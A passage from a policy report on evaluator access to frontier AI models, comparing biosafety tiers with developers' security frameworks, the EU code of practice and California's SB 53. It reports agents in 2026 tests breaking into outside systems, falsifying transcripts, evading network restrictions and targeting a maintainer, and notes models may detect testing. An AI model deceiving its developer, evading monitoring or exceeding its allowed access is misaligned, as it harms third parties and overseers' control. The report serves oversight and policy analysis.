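
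Other companies reported little or nothing. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's documents didn't specify. The last four didn't answer the survey, so some may have arranged tests without disclosing them.

Some companies had reported giving more access in 2025. In answers that the Future of Life Institute published that year, xAI said it had given outsiders a helpful-only or base model for more than five weeks, and Z.ai said it had given them such a model without limits on use. The longest access Google DeepMind reported giving was three to five weeks, compared with two to three weeks in 2026. The models and tests differ, so this doesn't prove a general decline, but there is no sign that access has been getting deeper.

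The EU's code of practice may eventually change that. The institute's summary of the code lists activations among the things companies should give outside evaluators where adequate. But Apollo Research reads that list as covering in-house evaluators, and wants the EU to clarify what outside evaluators should get.

Deeper access won't help much if evaluators test the wrong version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed the fix. Even full access to the model's activations would not have let AISI check that claim, because it needed to test the safeguards that OpenAI was about to release.

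## Access tiers modelled on biosafety

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens also have to let some people handle hazardous material while keeping it from everyone else. They grade their precautions, so routine work stays easy and the most dangerous work happens in only a few places. AI developers have started to build graded schemes, though mostly for customers rather than evaluators.

### How biosafety levels work

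The main US manual, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, describes four biosafety levels. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building design, and adds to the level below.

| Level | Typical organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene, work on an open bench |
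| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, ventilated safety cabinets for work that could create droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All work with the organism in cabinets, air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, in an isolated part of the building |

A biosafety level describes how a laboratory works. Biologists classify organisms separately, in four risk groups, according to how much harm they cause and whether there is a treatment. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* explains that the two scales correlate but are not the same, and that a risk assessment determines how closely they match. HIV, for example, is in Risk Group 3, but a laboratory can test patients' blood for it at level 2. Growing large amounts of concentrated virus calls for level 3.

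According to Tradeline, which covers the design of research buildings, a laboratory following the manual first assesses the hazards of the organism, then those of the procedure. It chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions, and has specialists review the plan before work begins. It also considers whether its staff have the training and habits to control the hazards. At levels 3 and 4, someone must verify that the facility works as designed before it opens, and check it again every year. Staff must report any accident that may have exposed someone.

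CDC says the manual is advisory and not meant as regulation, but much of it is binding in practice because funders and regulators require laboratories to follow it.

### Who may handle the most dangerous organisms

Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents. To prevent deliberate misuse, the US has separate rules for "select agents", a list of organisms and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. (In biology, an agent is an organism or toxin, not an AI system.)

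A laboratory has to register before it can hold a select agent, and the FBI checks everyone who asks for access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. FBI analysts take each person's fingerprints and search criminal, immigration and national security databases to see whether the person is a "restricted person", whom the law bars from access. Restricted persons include fugitives and people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison.

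Access to the most dangerous select agents, called Tier 1, requires more than passing the FBI check. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* explains that the laboratory must also assess whether the person is suitable, for instance by looking at their work history, and keep this assessment up to date. If the laboratory learns that someone has become a restricted person, the Federal Select Agent Program requires its responsible official to remove their access immediately and notify the programme.

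Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a person has access if they can get hold of the organism, even if they never touch it. A visitor who can't get hold of it doesn't need a check, but should have an approved escort. By this standard, an administrator who could copy a model's weights would need approval even if they had never sent the model a prompt.

The rules on people and the biosafety levels don't always match in strictness. Tuberculosis research generally requires level 3 but no FBI check, because the bacterium isn't a select agent. The anthrax bacterium is a Tier 1 select agent, yet laboratories can do some diagnostic work with it at level 2.

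### What the parts would be in an evaluation

| Biosafety | Model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Organism | The exact version of the model, including its safeguards and any fine-tuning |
| Procedure | What the model has to do, with which tools, for how long and in how many copies |
| Facility | The test environment, the servers that hold the weights and the place where evaluators store transcripts |
| Approved person | A named individual with permission to run a stated test until a stated date |

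The version matters because two models with identical weights can present different hazards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. The procedure matters at least as much. A model can't break into anything by answering multiple-choice questions about hacking, but it may be able to if it can run commands.

The following tiers are illustrative, and no one has adopted them. They grade containment and personnel separately, as the American rules for pathogens do.

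| Containment tier | When it applies | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model only answers questions, and the answers are harmless | An ordinary account |
| 2 | The model only answers questions, but the answers may be hazardous | Restricted storage for transcripts |
| 3 | The model runs commands in an isolated environment | A check of the isolation before each test |
| 4 | The model can reach outside systems | Limits on what it can reach, and a person watching who can stop the run |

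Tier A is open to anyone with an account. Tier B users need an identity check. Tier C users need a background check, continuing review and approval for each test.

A general-knowledge quiz given to a public model with safeguards belongs in 1A. Any customer could run the same quiz, so stricter rules would slow the work down without making anyone safer.

A biology test of a helpful-only model belongs in 2C. Without tools, the model can't act on anything outside the conversation, so an elaborate sandbox would add little protection. The danger is that people could misuse its answers, so the checks on staff and the storage of transcripts matter most. If the evaluators later let the model operate laboratory equipment, the test would need a higher containment tier but the same people tier.

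An unguarded cyber agent with internet access belongs in tier 4C. AISI's July tests would have been in this tier, and a stricter background check on AISI's staff would not have stopped the agents from targeting a software maintainer. Removing internet access would move the test down to 3C and save evaluators the work of supervising the connection, which gives them a reason to ask whether they need it.

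On one scale instead of two, the cyber test would probably rank above the biology test. Someone might then wrongly conclude that the biology test needs weaker checks on its staff.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI launched a scheme for cybersecurity work on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes it as a pilot "identity and trust-based framework". OpenAI introduced it because someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may want to fix them or exploit them, and the wording of the request often doesn't reveal which.

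By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the responses at each level to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but did not use it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised work such as penetration testing, wrote the exploit and used it on a live target.

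In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two approved tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with requests for things like exploit chains and login bypasses.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
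| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the filters around the model, but this made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused. An evaluator with Blue access would therefore learn very little about how well GPT-5.6 Sol could do the most dangerous tasks. A Red customer has something close to an unguarded model for this type of work.

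The current rules also depend on the model. According to OpenAI, approved Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval besides Red. Users have to turn on reduced refusals for each request or session, which is sensible because an employee with high-level access doesn't need reduced refusals for tasks like writing an email.

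Individuals can apply only for Blue. They go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and must log in with a physical security key. But OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Its notice doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had gained access who shouldn't have.

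### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, an obvious precaution after the reported breach through a contractor in April. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, so keeping defenders out would also have been harmful.

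Anthropic now runs a broader scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. Before October it had a single level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
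| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security | Multifactor authentication, keys replaced weekly | Also company devices, control of outbound traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection |

This is the closest of these schemes to biosafety, because it grades the purpose, the people and the place together. The top tier involves the government, as the select-agent rules do. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for that tier. The organisation has to name the activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access.

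The checks are weaker than those for select agents, though. Organisations attest that they have the required security controls, whereas federal inspectors visit laboratories that hold select agents. The applicant, not the FBI, is responsible for background checks. Anthropic does ask for some evidence it can verify independently, such as a listing in a public register.

The user limits also apply to each organisation separately, so they don't cap the total number of people with access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Fewer than 300 organisations are registered to hold select agents in the US, and a developer would probably struggle to check so many more applicants as thoroughly.

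### Biology programmes and wider proposals

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. In August, Anthropic said that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug-development questions because the answers could also help someone make a weapon. It was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By the time Anthropic released *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, separate from the one for cybersecurity. Separate programmes make sense because a vaccine researcher rarely needs help with hacking.

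None of these programmes was designed for dangerous-capability evaluations. A defender who gets access can study their own software, but an outside evaluator may need to ask about pathogens, fine-tune the model or test whether it deceives people. Hurel and colleagues likewise note that Trusted Access for Cyber doesn't cover other kinds of tests. Their own controls include access tiers for evaluators, but when they wrote in May, there was no shared international standard for such access.

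Other proposals grade different things. The AL1 to AL3 levels describe how deeply an evaluator can examine a model, not whether the evaluator is trustworthy. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which take their name from biosafety, set protections for a model as a whole. Some biosecurity researchers have proposed tiers for biological data, so that only approved users could train models on the data most useful for designing dangerous pathogens.

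### Where the analogy is weak

A thief can copy model weights perfectly or take a small sample of a pathogen culture, and either theft may leave nothing visibly missing. The two thefts differ more in what the thief needs afterwards. Growing and spreading a pathogen takes skill and equipment, whereas someone with stolen weights can run them on rented chips. Stolen weights can also cross the world in hours. A laboratory can prevent some thefts by searching bags at the door, but a developer has to watch every network connection.

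The more important difference for the design of a test environment is that an AI agent can search for weaknesses, whereas a virus may escape through a torn glove but doesn't look for one. A more capable agent will also find weaknesses that its predecessor missed. A test environment that was safe for last year's model may therefore be unsafe for this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

This also makes several layers of containment less reliable. Suppose that each of two layers has a 1 percent chance of failing during a run. If the failures are independent, both will fail in only

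$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 run in 10,000. That may be a fair approximation for a glove and an air filter. But if an agent that gets through the first layer finds a password there that opens the second, both fail in 1 run in 100. Over 5,000 runs, the expected number of escapes rises from 0.5 to 50. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the layers different credentials and different software, but they can't rule it out.

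Another objection is that the scheme is circular. Biologists usually know roughly what they are working with and can look up its risk group. But evaluators test a model because they don't know how dangerous it is, so they have to choose the precautions before they have the result that should determine them.

Biologists also sometimes have to choose safeguards with incomplete information. In early 2020, when little was known about the virus that causes COVID-19, CDC advised laboratories to grow it only at biosafety level 3 but allowed routine diagnostic testing at level 2. CDC could tell that growing the virus was riskier than testing a swab before it fully understood the virus. When information is missing, the usual advice is to consider extra safeguards until more data arrive.

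### Biosafety's own accidents

Biosafety is also an imperfect model. In June 2014, CDC scientists working with anthrax at level 3 prepared samples that they thought contained no live bacteria. They sent the samples to colleagues in level 2 laboratories, who handled them without adequate protection. The mistake was discovered about a week later, when bacteria grew on a plate that should have stayed empty. Dozens of staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. A year later, the US military disclosed that a laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing it was dead.

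The tests in Irregular's environment failed in much the same way, because nobody checked that it was offline. Tiers don't protect anyone when people assign a test to the wrong one. The most useful lesson from the anthrax cases is probably to verify the fact that justifies the lower tier. A lab can do this by trying to grow the bacteria, and an evaluator can do it by trying to reach the internet from the test environment.

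Reporting is uneven too. US laboratories must tell the government about any theft, loss or release of a select agent, but they haven't had to report every accident with other pathogens to one national system. So nobody knows the true accident rate, and a laboratory that reports more accidents than others may just be more honest. Tradeline describes a partial remedy at Colorado State University, where staff can report near misses without fear of punishment. A university official thinks this has probably prevented accidents and infections, though the university is judging its own programme.

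AI developers have an even stronger reason not to report near misses, since a report could lead to a lawsuit. A reporting scheme would have to cover small events, such as an agent trying and failing to reach an external address, because these reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt.

### Using tiers when the danger is unknown

These weaknesses are good reasons not to treat a tier as a guarantee, but less convincing reasons to abandon tiers, because evaluators have to choose some level of precaution anyway. Without a scheme, they tend to reuse the precautions they took last time. AISI did roughly this when it kept allowing internet access as its agents became more capable.

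Evaluators can deal with much of the uncertainty by increasing a model's access in stages. A new model would start in at least the tier that its most dangerous predecessor needed. The evaluators would first question it without tools, then let it run commands offline, and consider an internet connection only after seeing how it behaved. They should treat good behaviour offline as limited evidence, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They would also have to reconsider the tier whenever someone fine-tuned the model or gave it a new tool.

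The main drawback of access tiers is the time that approval takes. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks but is currently taking longer, and outside evaluators have sometimes had less than a week with a new model. If developers waited until the model was ready to vet evaluators and inspect their test environment, these checks would use up the whole testing period. Biological laboratories get their staff and buildings approved before an experiment begins. If developers likewise approved evaluators and their test environments in advance, only the new model and the proposed test would need review when the model arrived.

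## What developers' security frameworks say about evaluations

Developers write their own safety frameworks, which they use to decide how well to protect a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several frameworks measure security on a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

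### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines each level by the strongest attacker that it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
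| 4 | A leading state hacking organisation in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the very best such organisations, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders are at level 3 because they already have access that an outsider would have to gain. A developer at level 2 can't be expected to stop even unskilled attacks by its own employees.

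RAND's priorities include keeping all copies of the weights on a few controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. Sending weights to an evaluator increases both the number of systems and the number of people. If a developer at security level 4 gives a copy to an evaluator at level 2, a thief only has to defeat level 2 security. RAND considers level 5 impossible for now and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

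The scale covers only the theft of weights. A company could reach level 5 and still let an evaluator misuse a helpful-only model, or let an agent break into somebody else's servers.

### What triggers stronger security

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outbound data.

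Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026 and now at version 3.4, keeps the AI Safety Levels only as names for existing protections. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

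| | What triggers stronger protection | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, automate research or commit sabotage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
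| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta (2025 version) | "High" or "critical" risk that the model would help cause a catastrophe | Senior leadership |

The frameworks differ in how much security they call for when a model reaches a threshold. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended RAND level 2 for its biological and cyber thresholds and level 4 for full automation of AI research. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and a standard called Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new standard an improvement. Anthropic recommends roughly RAND level 4 to the industry for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or dramatically speed up AI research. For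 its own models at the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests, but its policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so that ability alone doesn't trigger stronger security. The policy's sabotage threshold might apply, but it mainly concerns models with extensive access inside important organisations. Anthropic restricts cyber capabilities separately, through its access programmes.

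OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking and anticipated something like the events of July 2026. It warned that a model with High cyber ability that could work autonomously for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to manage. It therefore requires protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. It's unclear whether running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark counts as large-scale internal use. If it does, OpenAI's decision to run the ExploitGym test without monitoring the agents' reasoning is hard to reconcile with the framework.

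### Insiders, contractors and test versions

In May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get access to one through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model.

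This is reasonable if the danger depends mostly on how many people have access. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon, 50 evaluators would add very little risk. But people who want a weapon have a reason to seek work that gives them access, so evaluators aren't a random sample of users.

Anthropic's policy is much stricter for models that can automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from using a model to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, which would include most helpful-only models. However, Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it on its own.

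OpenAI's framework mentions malicious insiders in connection with Critical models. Meta's 2025 framework reduces insider risk by limiting access to a core research team for high-risk models and to a small number of experts for critical ones.

OpenAI's framework also calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, but the main text sets no separate security standard for that version. Anthropic's 2024 policy addressed testing more directly, requiring access controls and monitoring for safety testing, internal use and trusted users instead of the intensive attacks on safeguards required before general release. That made sense because trying to jailbreak a model without safeguards would reveal nothing.

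The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, did not cover these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

In April, Anthropic also learnt from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks. This may be the same episode as the Discord group's access, since the month, the model and the link to a contractor match. Neither problem required anyone to breach the security around the weights. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic didn't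 have to disclose much of what is in the later report.

### Testing a model before securing it

Frameworks that base security on test results have a timing problem because the developer improves security only after testing shows that the model is dangerous. Until then, the model has protections chosen for a less dangerous model, while evaluators work with its least guarded version.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after tests over the previous few days, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model already in development. *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It presumably had much of this ability before the first worrying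 test result.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI described the stronger safeguards for Astra separately, in September.

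A developer can try to avoid this by setting an alarm below the real threshold. The alarm has to allow for the time it takes to improve security and for the gap between tests:

$$\text{warning needed} = \text{upgrade time} + \text{test interval}.$$

By May 2026, Anthropic was working on a wide range of security improvements, and it aims to complete a strong majority of them by July 2027, about 14 months later. Its 2024 policy called for comprehensive tests at least every six months. A developer that took 14 months to improve its security and tested every six months would need about 20 months' warning.

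For Astra, the alarm would have had to go off in January 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. An alarm sensitive enough to go off that early would probably also have gone off for many harmless models.

Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold safety buffer between the models the company tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed figure in 2024 because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to show how large the buffer should be.

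The frameworks now protect untested models to different degrees:

| Framework | Protection before a test confirms the danger |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Applies some protections before a model reaches a threshold, as part of normal development |
| Anthropic | Keeps ASL-3 as a minimum for relevant models, and can treat the AI-research threshold as met because of what it expects |
| OpenAI | Starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a threshold, and requires them during development if it forecasts Critical ability |
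| xAI (2025 version) | Uses one general standard, aimed at determined attackers who don't work for a state |
| Meta (2025 version) | Tightens access after assessing the risk |

Google DeepMind makes the clearest general commitment to acting early, but it doesn't specify how early (Google DeepMind, 2025), so outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept that commitment. xAI's standard doesn't depend on a test, so it avoids the timing problem for the attackers it covers, but it offers no assurance against states. Meta's approach, as written, leaves the biggest gap.

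Anthropic has already used its forward-looking trigger. Its threshold for automated research counts as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably caused by AI doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

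This avoided waiting for a dangerous model to fail a test, but Anthropic's security work was still unfinished. The company had thought the threshold might be reached as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. One goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to centrally monitor all important AI development for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The broader security improvements are due six months later.

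The warning may also have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold by then, almost four months before Anthropic's announcement.

The timing problem is worst for protections that take months to build, such as securing a data centre against attack by a state, because they have to be in place before anyone knows whether a particular model needs them. A developer needs only a day or so to limit the number of copies of the model, set expiry dates on credentials and disconnect a test environment, so it can do all of this before the first test.

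### Who checks that developers follow their frameworks

Anthropic has the most detailed oversight arrangements of the three leading developers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and a third party reviews compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure rather than outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time without finding out whether a contractor could access an unguarded model.

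Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic says that it has met that threshold as a company but that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hasn't, so it's unclear whether the next Risk Report will need an outside review.

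The policy also lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request a review, and the company has arranged some outside scrutiny itself. For its review, METR had a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it kept some independence.

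OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of dangerous abilities when the company thinks a model needs deeper examination and such testing is "available and feasible". According to an outside analysis of version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the new governance section is thin and external accountability is limited.

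The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025. It describes how member companies can arrange assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. But each company decides when an assessment is appropriate, so evaluators can't use the report to claim a right to access or to settle a dispute about how much access is safe.

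### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to creating such a right. It explains how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations are legally binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Developers that sign the security chapter agree to protect their most advanced models throughout development and use, not only after a worrying test result. They must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders, and account for the capabilities they expect their models to have. This addresses the timing problem better than most of the companies' own frameworks do, although developers can still phase in protections as a model improves.

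The code's security measures for unreleased weights include:

- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption, and strict limits on who and what can reach them
- background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to them
- sandboxes and other measures to stop a model from copying itself out

A register could have helped OpenAI in July, when it found another copy of a model family six days after it thought it had secured every copy.

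The code also requires independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluation teams should get adequate access, time and information. Depending on the test, access can include a helpful-only version of the model, its reasoning and its activations. After release, developers must also give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not train on those evaluators' tests without permission.

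These duties conflict. Developers secure a model by limiting how many people can reach it and what they can see, but testing it properly requires letting in more people and giving them the most dangerous version. The code tells developers to consider the security risks of evaluators' access and to take suitable precautions, but doesn't say which duty should take priority.

It also counts evaluators as qualified only if they have appropriate information security. That's sensible, but a developer with very strict security requirements could rule out most small evaluators and then report that it found nobody suitable. The EU's AI Office can question such a decision and also test models itself.

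### Reporting incidents

Under the code, a developer has to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious incident. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there's an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

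- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

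The last category leaves out behaviour that an evaluation was designed to produce.

The events of summer 2026 fit these definitions unevenly. The judgements below are rough, and neither a court nor a regulator has confirmed them.

| Incident | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly reportable as deception of the developer |
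| Anthropic's models break into companies in Irregular's tests | Probably reportable, at least where agents took or deleted data | Probably not, since there were no injuries and no known deception of Anthropic |
| Agents target outsiders in AISI's test | Doubtful, since AISI found no resulting harm | Probably not, since the agents deceived outsiders, not their developer |

The Hugging Face break-in may be reportable under SB 53 because agents falsified their transcripts and got round OpenAI's network restrictions. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI. It's less certain that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

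OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Its first report would have been due on 25 July under the EU code and on 4 August under SB 53. Reports to the AI Office are normally confidential, so outsiders wouldn't know whether OpenAI filed one. The European Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI for missing the July deadline, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August.

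The laws also differ on unreleased models. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, which could have excluded the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, so the exemption might not have covered the whole incident. SB 53 covers internal models but excludes most break-ins that don't injure anyone. If an unreleased model stole a company's data without deceiving its own developer, the attack could fall outside both laws.

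Under both laws, the deadline starts only when the developer knows about the problem. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and no reporting rule would have helped it notice sooner. Requiring developers to keep and search the records of their cyber tests would probably have revealed more than a shorter deadline.

SB 53 makes developers' published promises more enforceable. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. But Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its Preparedness Framework. A company that breaks a promise in its better-known policy therefore may not be breaking the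 law.

Meeting the legal requirements doesn't guarantee that a framework is good. METR (2025) put together a sample framework, mainly from the EU code and partly from SB 53, and warned that it didn't believe the result reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### What changed after the summer

The companies changed their practices faster than they changed their frameworks. OpenAI is the only one of the three leading developers known to have begun rewriting its main framework after the Hugging Face attack. It told Axios that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, and that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. The rewritten framework doesn't appear to be out yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes sandboxes for research, close monitoring of models used internally, and incident disclosure.

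Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, before the company knew about the break-ins, and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic. The policy therefore still has no cyber threshold. Outside the policy, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor them. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended. These controls would cover some internal tests that the policy doesn't mention.

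Anthropic updated its security roadmap in October. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but it has since built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mostly left out physical security.

Another October result could reduce the number of outsiders who need access. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological filters and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. But a thief could use the system to find jailbreaks.

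Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's security framework dates from April, and the company still listed it as the latest in July. No later version has been widely reported, although Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into companies' systems.

Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually do. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support this, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

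## How government institutes handle pre-deployment access

Developers give government evaluators some of the models with the fewest safeguards available outside the company. The best-known evaluators, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, depend on developers' consent because neither has a legal right to access a model.

### A model's route through AISI

AISI began building its testing team in November 2023. When it described its early lessons in 2024, it had reported results for four models and run several pre-release tests. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 models, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report. It hasn't published a full list, so outsiders can't tell which models it hasn't tested.

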